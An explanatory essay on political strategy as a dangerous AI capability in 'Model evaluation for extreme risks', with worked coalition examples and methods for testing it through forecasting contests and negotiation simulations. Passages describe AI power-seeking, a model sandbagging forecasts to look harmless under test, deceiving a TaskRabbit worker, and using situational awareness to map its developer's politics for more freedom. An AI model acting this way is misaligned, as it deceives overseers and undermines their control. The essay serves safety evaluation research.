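# Political strategy as a dangerous capability in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023)

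## What the 2023 paper says about political strategy

In AI safety, political strategy is an AI model's ability to do the reasoning about people and the planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., May 2023) lists it as one of nine "dangerous capabilities". A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause harm on a very large scale, whether or not the model is inclined to do it. The list concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which a developer trains once and people then use for many purposes.

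The paper has 21 authors. Ten, including the lead author Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind. The others came from its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, three policy organisations, universities in Britain and Canada, and the Alignment Research Center, a research group whose evaluations team was already testing models before release.

Developers were already testing their models for gender and racial bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed adding tests for far larger harms, with dangerous capability evaluations to test what a model can do and alignment evaluations to test what it is inclined to do. To evaluate a model's capability for political strategy, a tester might ask it to plan how a minister could take over a divided cabinet, then have experts grade the plan. To evaluate its alignment, the tester would give it an opportunity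 to scheme on its own initiative and watch what it does. Developers would use both results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell regulators and how closely to guard it. Even well-intentioned developers need these tests, because models pick up capabilities in training that nobody meant to give them.

### The wording of the entry

The entry for political strategy is two sentences long. In the first, the model can do the "social modelling and planning" that an actor needs to "gain and exercise political influence", "not just on a micro-level" but in settings with "multiple actors and rich social context". The second gives an example, high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" puts all nine descriptions under the heading "Could include" and calls the list non-exhaustive,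 so the entry is closer to a sketch than a definition.

Social modelling means working out what people and groups want, believe and are likely to do, including in response to one another. Suppose a minister has a bill that any of three parties could sink. The minister uses social modelling to work out that the smallest party will vote for the bill only if it looks like a defeat for the largest. Planning is then deciding whom to approach first, what to offer, and what to keep quiet until after the vote. The entry describes the modelling and planning "necessary" for influence, and doesn't mention money, a following or a gift for speeches. An AI model qualifies if it can do the modelling and planning, whether or not it gains influence.

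The phrase "for an actor" does not specify who gains the influence. The actor may be a user, such as a candidate, a lobbyist, or a general who wants to become president. It may also be the model, acting on aims that nobody gave it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Shevlane and colleagues cite, is about the model as actor and uses a stricter standard. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner only if it chooses its actions in order to further some objective, so a language model that writes an excellent business plan because it was prompted to does not qualify. A model that wrote excellent political plans when prompted would have the capability described in the 2023 entry, even if it had no aims at all.

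People who use an AI to gain political power can also help the AI gain power for itself. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees smarter than people, keeping them in a laboratory and rewarding them for useful work. If the chimps can help someone win a senate race, some candidates will use them, and the candidates who refuse will lose. The more people use the chimps' advice, the more influence the chimps have, and the more chances they get to seek power for themselves.

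"Gain and exercise" covers both getting influence and using it. A system can also have influence without holding office, for example through lobbying, regulatory capture, sowing mistrust in institutions, or backing particular candidates or dictators, all of which Carlsmith lists as routes for a misaligned system. The entry doesn't say how much influence counts, so influence over a parish council would fit the wording as well as influence over a cabinet. The sense of scale has to come from elsewhere in the paper.

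"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also does not explain "micro-level". The term most naturally means dealing with one person or a few at a time, such as persuading an official to sign something. "Not just" includes that ability and adds situations where each party's move changes what the others will do, and where old loyalties and local rules matter. The entry does not mention coalitions. Readers may reasonably infer coalition-building from "multiple actors", but a model that could set rivals against each other without ever assembling an alliance would fit the wording equally well.

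### Why political strategy is on the list

Shevlane and colleagues never argue separately for including political strategy in their list of dangerous capabilities, so readers have to infer the argument from what they write about the whole list, starting with their definition of extreme risk. They count a harm as extreme if it is large enough in scale, suggesting tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or if it severely disrupts the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption are war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-led organisations.

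Political strategy falls under the paper's definition of extreme risk mainly because the definition covers social and political disruption as well as deaths and economic damage. Without that criterion, a model that helped someone subvert an election without bloodshed might not qualify. Disruption includes disempowerment, so a public's loss of control over its government is itself a harm, and political influence is about the most direct way to cause it.

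"Model evaluation for extreme risks" describes most of the nine capabilities as offensive, meaning that they are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Some, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, would instead help a misaligned model evade human oversight. The paper gives persuasion, cyber-offense and weapons acquisition as examples of offensive capabilities. It does not say which group political strategy belongs to, but it is almost certainly the offensive one.

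"Model evaluation for extreme risks" cites Carlsmith on the disempowerment of publics and governments, and Carlsmith had already included "business/military/political strategy" among the tasks that confer significant power on whoever performs them at an advanced level. Carlsmith's account of how an AI system might get power draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described a set of "superpowers" useful to an AI that wants to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists strategizing and social manipulation as separate superpowers. Political strategy combines the planning involved in strategizing with the understanding of people involved in social manipulation.

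The argument is weakest in moving from a clever plan to actual influence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but meaningful political influence still requires an audience and access to platforms. CSIS recommends that evaluators measure how much closer a capability brings a particular actor to a specified harm. Shevlane and colleagues concede some of this in a footnote, where they say that extreme harm is hard to cause and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. But they also argue that the model need not supply everything, since the riskiest cases combine several capabilities, and a user, hired workers or another AI system can provide those the model lacks.

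That answer works well for some actors and poorly for others. A brilliant plan is of little use to a lone user with no following. But a ruling party, an army faction or the owner of a television network already has an audience, and may lack only a good strategy.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a model be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Misuse means a person deliberately causing harm with the model, and misalignment means the model pursuing aims that its developer and user did not intend. A model's apparent good behaviour is therefore no reason to dismiss a worrying result. Behaviour does matter if the developer wants to release such a model, which requires very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will act as intended. Shevlane (2023)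 called this an unusually high standard of safety in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the blog post that accompanied the paper. The rule applies to a model's whole set of capabilities, so political strategy alone need not trigger it.

Considering misuse as well as misalignment matters a good deal for political strategy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that even aligned, generally intelligent AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A model that faithfully serves its user is the kind of adviser a would-be autocrat wants. The alignment evaluations in Shevlane et al. partly address this by also checking whether a model resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities. But a malicious user is easier to spot when asking for a nerve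 agent than when asking for a plan to win over wavering legislators, because honest politicians regularly want such plans too.

### Political influence and the paper's scope

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" leaves structural risks out of scope. These risks depend mainly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces outside the model, and Shevlane et al. exclude them because testing a model reveals less about them. But political influence also depends heavily on outside forces, such as electoral rules, personal favours and whether the army intervenes. Read literally, the paper lists political strategy as a dangerous capability but excludes much of the harm it could lead to.

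Part of the trouble is the definition of structural risk. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" takes the idea from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), but the 2019 article defined it differently, even though Allan Dafoe is also the last-listed author of the 2023 paper. The 2019 test was whether a change in one agent's behaviour could have made the harm much less likely. The article's example of structural risk was the European railway system before 1914. On one prominent account, its interlocking schedules pushed states towards all-or-nothing mobilisation, although nobody misused the railways and they worked as intended. By that test, a coup that a plotter could not have planned without a model is misuse rather than a structural risk, even if its success depends on circumstances, because it would not happen without the plotter or the model's help.

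*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, also sets structural risks aside. Its definition is close to the 2019 article's and covers harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or that system's safeguards. The 2023 paper defines structural risks more loosely, as those that "depend especially heavily" on outside forces. Jess Whittlestone, another of the 2023 paper's 21 authors, helped to write *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which warns in a note about similar wording. It says that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

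Some political harms are structural on either definition. Suppose every party in a country takes on a model as its strategist because its rivals have done so. Dafoe described this mechanism, for technology in general, in an interview with 80,000 Hours: once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose out. Public discourse in such a country could decline badly without there being any single bad actor to remove. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" includes a significant decline in public discourse among its examples of extreme risks, but testing one model for political strategy would reveal very little about whether such a decline was coming.

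In cases that involve a plotter, human or otherwise, one possible reply is that a tester can measure the skill even where nobody can measure its effect. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" does not spell this out, but its entry on political strategy is consistent with it, since the entry covers only modelling and planning. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the absolute capability of a system making a bid for power from the opposition it meets. Success depends on both, but a test can measure the capability. Success in hacking also depends on the defences of the day, and that is no reason to leave hacking skill untested. Political strategy is somewhat harder to test than hacking, though, because a tester can copy a computer network into a laboratory and attack it there, which nobody can do with an electorate.

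Shah and colleagues would typically use dangerous capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability for serious misuse and so needs no safeguards against it. But a test may miss skills that better prompting would have brought out, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative margin of safety. A low score therefore can't by itself establish that a model lacks a skill. A high score shows that a model has at least that much skill, but it doesn't guarantee any level of influence. Shevlane acknowledges in the blog post that model evaluation will miss some risks because they depend too much on forces in society. For example, a mediocre strategist may be enough against a weak state, while even a superb one may not help its user against alert opponents.

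## How to tell political strategy from the paper's other dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. In brief, a model that has them can do the following:

- Cyber-offense: find and exploit flaws in computer systems, avoid detection once inside, and slip subtle bugs into code it helps to write.
- Deception: tell believable lies, predict their effect on a person, keep track of what to withhold, and pass for a human.
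- Persuasion and manipulation: shape people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into things they would not otherwise do.
- Political strategy: do the social modelling and planning behind political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: get hold of existing weapons or help to build new ones, such as a bioweapon.
- Long-horizon planning: make plans with many dependent steps, in many fields, and adapt them to obstacles and adversaries.
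- AI development: build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or make people who build such systems much more productive.
- Situational awareness: tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself, such as which company trained it.
- Self-proliferation: break out of the computers it runs on, earn money, rent more computing power and run many other AI systems.

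The paper's dangerous capabilities overlap. Self-proliferation, for example, may involve persuading an engineer to break the rules. Few people would mistake political strategy for hacking or building a bioweapon, but it is easier to confuse with persuasion, deception, long-horizon planning and situational awareness, partly because a politician may use several of these in the same day.

### Passing a bill in a 100-seat legislature

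Suppose four parties share the 100 seats of a legislature. The governing party has 40, a business party 25, a green party 20 and a farmers' party 15. The prime minister needs 51 votes to pass a bill on water rights.

The governing party can win with any one partner, since even the farmers bring it to 55 votes. The other three can win without it only if they all unite, because no two of them have more than 45 votes combined.

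The Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, quantifies this. When blocs join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal bloc is the one whose votes first bring the total to 51 or more. A bloc's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

Four blocs can join in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The governing party is pivotal whenever it comes second or third, which happens in 12 orders, so its index is 1/2. It isn't pivotal if it comes first, because it has only 40 votes, or last, because the other three have already won. The farmers are pivotal in the two orders where they come second, right after the governing party, and the two where they come third, after the greens and the business party. That gives them 4/24, or 1/6. The greens and the business party also get 1/6 each.

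So the farmers' 15 seats are as useful as the business party's 25. A prime minister who courts the business party because it is bigger may make bigger concessions without gaining anything extra.

That is a useful start, but the index leaves out ideology, trust and later votes. The greens may hate the bill, and the farmers may remember a promise that the prime minister broke last year. The prime minister may also need the business party for next month's budget, in which case snubbing it now could do more harm than the water bill does good. Size can matter again if party discipline is loose, because the bill can survive fourteen defections with the business party's support but only four with the farmers'.

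Suppose a political strategist is helping a prime minister win the farmers and the business party over to a deal. Social modelling is working out that the farmers want irrigation money and that their leader must not look subservient to the prime minister. Planning is deciding to settle with the farmers before approaching anyone else, and to hold the vote soon afterwards. Persuasion is talking the farmers' leader into the deal. Deception would be falsely telling that leader that the business party has already signed. The political strategy entry in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" covers only the social modelling and the planning.

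### Persuasion and deception

A model could be an excellent political strategist but a poor persuader. It might write the prime minister a private memo suggesting a way to win the farmers' votes for a bill: go to them, offer irrigation money, and let their leader announce it. The memo can be stiffly written, because the prime minister does the talking. The farmers don't have to change their minds about the bill's merits, since the offer changes what they get for voting yes.

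The opposite case is a model that can persuade whoever it talks to but cannot work out whom to approach. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, came close to building one. They trained a small model of about 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for shifting another AI model's stance on contested claims. It became about as persuasive as much larger models. The training did not require it to choose among several listeners or predict how one would react to a deal with another.

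Cheng and You did not test the model's political skill, so the claim that it has none is an inference. Their results also concern simulated listeners. The 45 people they recruited judged whether the listening model's reactions were reasonable and were not targets of persuasion themselves.

Some researchers put political influence under persuasion. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with superhuman persuasion skills could greatly influence world affairs, especially where a few people hold most of the power. If one ruler decides everything, a model mainly has to persuade that ruler. But in the 100-seat legislature, a model working for the greens could win over the entire business party and still be six votes short.

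Persuasion doesn't require deception, either. Cheng and You build on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender influences a receiver by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose the farmers' leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the water bill would raise farm incomes, and will back it only if the chance is at least 50%. The prime minister commissions a study and openly sets out how it will work. The study will always come out favourable if the bill would raise incomes, and three times in seven if it wouldn't.

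The chance of a favourable result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the favourable results are correct. A favourable result therefore raises the leader's estimate to 50%, which is just enough for the leader to back the bill. The leader reasons correctly, knows how the study works and is told no lies, but still backs the bill 60% of the time, twice as often as if the study were always accurate.

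A strategist can work without lying, for example by having the prime minister offer the irrigation money in public. A model could also be a skilled liar without being a strategist. It might pose convincingly as a business party aide by email for weeks but have no idea how to use the access it gains. Or it might convince the farmers' leader that the business party has signed, but fail to foresee that the two leaders will talk that evening and discover the lie. The paper's entry on deception includes predicting the effect of a lie on "a human". Predicting whom that person will talk to next, and what the two of them will then do, is closer to political strategy.

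### Long-horizon planning and situational awareness

Under the paper's entry on long-horizon planning, a model has to plan within and across many domains and cope with unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. A model could meet most of that standard and still be very bad at politics. For example, it might plan the construction of a dam over ten years and reschedule sensibly after floods and late deliveries, but list parliamentary approval as a task for week 3 with no plan for winning the votes.

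A model can be good at political strategy without being good at long-horizon planning. Two hours before a vote, it might give the prime minister superb advice to ring the farmers' leader, offer the irrigation money, and say nothing to the greens until afterwards. That plan has three steps and is finished the same day. The same model might lose track of a plan that lasted a year. It would then be much less useful to someone trying to take over a party, which usually takes far longer than winning a vote, so the most dangerous strategists will probably be good long-horizon planners too.

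In the 2023 list, situational awareness means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, rather than political judgement. A model can have either without the other. It might think the legislature is part of a novel and not know who trained it, but still advise going to the farmers. Or it might recognise that the legislature is a test and name the company running it, but fail to notice that 40 plus 15 is enough.

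Carlsmith uses a similar term, "strategic awareness", for a system whose plans rely on a reasonably accurate understanding of the effects of gaining and keeping power. This is closer to political strategy, but a system could understand why power is useful without knowing how to win a majority vote.

Political strategy and situational awareness are more worrying together. A model with both could analyze the politics within its own developer, working out which engineers have administrative access, who would object to giving the model more freedom, and whose support would be decisive.

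### Combining capabilities and getting help

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine capabilities, some of them supplied by people or other AI systems. They leave the question of which combinations are worst to further research.

In politics, help with persuasion is easy to find. A prime minister already persuades people for a living, and a shyer client could hire a lobbyist or pass the model's strategy memo to a second model that is better at talking. A model that only writes memos can therefore still be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly point out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

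People may not know what they are helping with. Shevlane and colleagues mention an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. A political plot could likewise involve canvassers who believe they are working for an ordinary campaign.

A low persuasion score is therefore little reassurance about a model that is strong at strategy. A low strategy score is also little reassurance about a persuasive model, because an experienced party manager may already have a strategy and need the model only to talk to a million voters.

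However, people hired to help can refuse, make mistakes or talk to a journalist, and each person who lies for a plot is another potential witness. A single model with strategy, persuasion and deception could do without most of them, so the combination is more dangerous in one model than across a team, at least for a plot that depends on secrecy.

### Bostrom's division of the same skills

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides these capabilities differently. His six "superpowers" are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing includes planning and forecasting to reach a distant goal, while social manipulation includes "social and psychological modeling" as well as persuasion. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) paraphrase much the same skills but combine them in one list.

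Political strategy draws on both of Bostrom's categories, strategizing and social manipulation, and the paper's example of forecasting competitions would fall under strategizing. In the water bill example, Bostrom would group understanding the farmers' leader with persuading that leader, while "Model evaluation for extreme risks" groups it with deciding when to hold the vote.

The resemblance is close, but the 2023 paper doesn't cite Bostrom. His ideas may have reached it through Carlsmith, but there is no good reason to call his list a source of the entry. The two lists also set very different standards. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A model could advise a prime minister very well without coming close to that standard.

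### Whether political strategy is only planning plus persuasion

Political strategy isn't redundant with long-horizon planning and persuasion, because it also requires anticipating how several actors will respond to one another. A model with both skills could therefore still fail at it. Persuasion also isn't a necessary part of political strategy, as the example of the memo-writing model shows.

Suppose the water bill includes 100 million in spending to share out. The prime minister offers the farmers 30 million and keeps 70 million for the governing party's own districts. The greens and the business party, who get nothing, can offer the farmers 40 million to pass a rival bill and split the other 60 million between themselves. The prime minister can then offer the greens 35 million to switch sides, and so on.

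No division of the money is safe from this. A division is safe only if every possible majority already holds the whole 100 million, because otherwise its members could do better by joining forces. Each pairing of the governing party with the farmers, the greens or the business party would have to hold all of it, which is possible only if the governing party has everything. But then the other three parties have nothing, and with their combined 60 votes they can take all the money.

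So a model could plan an approach to the farmers and win them over on Monday, then lose them on Tuesday to a counter-offer. A better strategist would expect that offer and either choose terms the others can't match, such as a seat in the cabinet, or hold the vote on Monday afternoon.

The sceptic can reply that this is simply good planning, since the 2023 entry on long-horizon planning already mentions adapting to adversaries, and Bostrom counted overcoming intelligent opposition as a use of strategizing. This objection is better than the original one, but it doesn't explain how the planner knows what the others will do. A chess program can predict its opponent's replies without any social modelling because the opponent's aim and legal moves are fixed. The farmers' aims are partly hidden, are not simply the opposite of the prime minister's, and may change when the greens call. Sienicki and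 Sienicki also treat strategic competence as a condition for catastrophe separate from general capability.

Whether real models can have one of these skills without the others is an empirical question. Bostrom thought it unclear whether a machine could have some of his superpowers for long without acquiring the rest. Even if models usually gain the skills together, developers still have to decide which ones to test. Some later safety frameworks include persuasion but leave out political strategy, and a test of one-to-one persuasion could easily miss a model that is good at political strategy, such as the one that wrote the prime minister's memo.

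## How to test a model for political strategy

The obvious first test is the example that "Model evaluation for extreme risks" gives for this capability, forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. None of the early evaluations the paper describes tests for political strategy. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation, and OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help with hacking and buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing "Make-me-say", a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game tests whether a model can manipulate one person, without having to keep track of rivals or alliances.

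### Forecasting competitions

Entrants in a forecasting competition give probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall by June. The organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known.

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that two of them took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in early September 2026. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck plays a large part in who wins. The examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* are political: who will win Nepal's elections, and whether the US will attack Iran.

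Metaculus, the forecasting site behind the Cup, also runs a more careful comparison. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions in the spring 2026 round, and outside bot makers competed for $50,000. Each bot is one or more language models plus software that looks up news and combines their answers. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't earn a bot a place.

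The score depends on the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the bots gave the actual outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(50/60), or about −18.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 per question against the professionals. They improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 on questions from May to August (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap of 0.26 is like giving 50% where the professionals give 50.13%, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

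It is harder to tell how much of this is political skill. The spring questions came from 17 categories, including politics, geopolitics, elections, sport, space and cryptocurrencies, and Metaculus doesn't break down the results by category. The bots were ahead on numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Questions about elections and votes are usually yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the overall result may overstate the bots' skill at political forecasting. However, the samples were small, and Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between question types.

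In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that judgement and called AI systems close to top human performance. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. But Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that language models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, although it concedes that the sample is small.

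Good Judgment also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. The spring questions all resolved by May, but a plan to take over a party may run for years.

A competition made up only of political questions would be closer to what the 2023 entry describes. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, comes close to this. The group publishes experts' forecasts beside those of three AI forecasting companies for some of the same events. It also publishes the AI systems' reasoning, so readers can check whether a forecast was based on what the people involved want or only on how often such events happen.

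Toby Shevlane, the lead author of the 2023 paper, cofounded Mantic, one of the three companies. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. The best forecasting systems probably already meet the standard set by the paper's example.

### When a good score takes no political skill

A forecaster can get an excellent score while knowing almost nothing about politics. Testers usually grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (2024) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They average this over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

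*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) searched the records of the US Congress from 2015 onwards and found 558 bills with AI in their titles, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. Bills in general become law only slightly more often. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) counted 2,513 enacted out of nearly 70,000 between 2001 and 2015.

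Here is how four imaginary forecasters would score on the 558 bills. The last one picks out 20 bills as promising. Ten of those pass, and it misses the other four that pass.

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement over the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every bill | 0.250 | −922% |
| 0% for every bill | 0.025 | −3% |
| 2.5% for every bill (the base rate) | 0.024 | 0% |
| 50% for 20 promising bills, 1% for the rest | 0.016 | 34% |

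The second forecaster thinks no AI bill can ever pass, yet scores ten times better than the first. A low Brier score alone therefore doesn't demonstrate political skill.

The last column is more useful. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the base rate's score. For the last forecaster, the 20 promising bills add 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the total, the four missed bills add 4 × 0.99² = 3.92, and the remaining 534 together add about 0.05. The total is 8.97, compared with 13.65 for someone who says 2.5% every time, so the improvement is 1 − 8.97/13.65, or 34%. The raw scores differ by only 0.008, which would be easy to overlook.

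Even beating the overall base rate may take very little insight, because other crude rules often beat it. Le and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of 99 bills from the US and elsewhere, of which 38 had passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the model predicted correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86, while models that read a summary of the bill scored 0.80.

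The models reached 0.89 when Le and colleagues also gave them a dated list of events leading up to the bill. That beats the crude rule by only about three bills out of 99. A version with eight AI agents discussing each bill got 0.96, but it used models trained after most of the bills had passed or failed. Most of the models in the wider study date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a better guide to how to run the test than to what current models can do.

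A model can also score well by copying other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore have beaten most of them by repeating the price and so relying on other people's political judgement.

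Skill at prediction covers only the social modelling half of political strategy. Suppose a model correctly gives the prime minister's water bill a 30% chance of passing. The prime minister also wants to know how much offering irrigation money would raise that chance, compared with offering a cabinet seat. Whichever offer the prime minister makes, nobody finds out what the other would have achieved, so a forecasting competition can't score the comparison. A tester can compare the offers in a game or simulation by running the same negotiation once with each.

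### Games and simulated negotiations

Diplomacy is the best-known game of this kind. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They can break any promise. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

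Cicero was a specialised system. A planning program built for Diplomacy predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit those moves. General-purpose models can now play without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) found that even a fairly small model could reliably finish a match, and that larger models played best.

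Unlike forecasting, the game Diplomacy tests planning among several rivals. But every player knows that the others also want territory, so the game requires less social modelling than passing the water bill would.

In simulated coalition talks, the parties want different things. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) recreated the talks between the three parties that formed a government after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium: the nationalist N-VA, the centrist CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. They used each party's manifesto to train a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 to argue for that party, and let each version look up manifesto passages during the talks. The N-VA version also played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium. It drafted an agreement on each of 22 topics and revised it over four rounds.

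Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times, producing 2,629 policy measures, and had another model compare each measure with the real 2019 agreement. About 10% of the measures were fully in the agreement, 36% were partly in it and 54% were absent. The simulation did best on education, where three-quarters of the measures were at least partly in the agreement, and worst on finance, where about 28% were.

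Many of the measures absent from the real agreement contained invented detail. One set a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education, which appeared in neither the manifestos nor that agreement. About 22% of all measures had no basis in a manifesto or a party's opening position, and three-quarters of those were absent from the real agreement.

The match with the real agreement is weaker evidence of skill at political strategy than it seems. The 22 topics and the choice of parties came from that agreement, so the models never had to choose whom to govern with. Gemma 3 is also several years newer than the agreement, which may have been in its training data. And because parties carry out some of their promises, an agreement pasted together from the three manifestos, with no negotiation, would also match to some extent. That would be the right baseline, just as 2.5% is for AI bills.

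The simulation also gave the parties plausible shares of influence over the final text: 40% for N-VA, 32% for CD&V and 28% for Open Vld. Their shares of the coalition's seats were 50%, 27% and 23%. The coalition had 70 of 124 seats and needed 63, so even the smallest partner, with 16, could have brought the government down by leaving. If influence depended only on that power, each party would have a third. The simulated shares fall between an equal split and the seat shares, as a political scientist might expect, but N-VA's lead may also be partly because its model wrote the drafts.

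*Digital Pantheon* measures how realistic a whole negotiation is, not how good any one negotiator is. To test a model's political strategy, a tester could have the model negotiate for Open Vld, have another model or an experienced politician do the same against the same opponents, and compare what each gets for the party.

The opponents then become the weak point. Le and colleagues replayed 121 decisions in which simulated actors, such as governments and chipmakers, had accepted one another's proposals in talks over US export controls on chips. The actors took the proposed action 6% of the time if nobody proposed it, 36% of the time after hearing the full pitch, and 41% of the time if the prompt merely listed the action as an option. The arguments therefore had no measurable benefit beyond that of listing the action. A model could do very well against such opponents just by making many suggestions,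 but real party leaders are harder to win over.

Small changes to the instructions can also change which alliances form. In the same export-control scenario, none of 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese actors by default. When Le and colleagues told the actors to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Because a tester can get a cross-bloc deal by asking for one, it is hard to tell whether the model under test brokered it. Using people as opponents would solve much of this problem but take more money and time. Researchers already recruit people for studies of manipulation.

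### Leaks, weak prompting and deliberate failure

Any test that uses past events may measure memory. Le and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021, six questions about events from 2023 onwards. It produced the key facts for four, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, produced them for all six.

The evidence a tester supplies can also give away the outcome. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" from their bill summaries, but when they checked the lists of earlier events for 50 policies, they found 229 events that came from analyses published after the bill's date. Someone writing afterwards tends to pick out the events that turned out to matter. Competitions on future events avoid both problems. For other tests, Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

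Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been out for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus gives all its bots much the same simple prompt, while companies like Preseen spend months on theirs, although some of the gap may be due to differences between the models.

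Prize money helps because it gives bot makers a reason to get the best performance they can from a model. A developer testing its own model has less incentive to do this, since a high score may delay the release.

A model might also fail on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model could detect that it is being tested and deliberately behave as its testers would like. In a forecasting test, it could easily do this by giving a probability of 45% when its actual estimate is 70%, and testers couldn't tell from a single forecast whether the error was deliberate. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but that doesn't help if the model is aiming for a poor score to look harmless.

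Shevlane and colleagues recommend supplementing behavioural tests with methods for looking inside the model, including ways to detect when its answers contradict information stored there. A cruder check is to compare the accuracy of its political forecasts with that of its forecasts on another subject, such as company sales. A large gap between the two would be a reason to investigate further.

### From skill to influence

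CSIS objects that influence also takes an audience and access to platforms, so a model could pass all these tests and still give its user no influence. But some users already have both. CSIS compares the resources needed to cause a given harm to a ladder on which people start with different rungs in place, such as money, staff or a distribution network.

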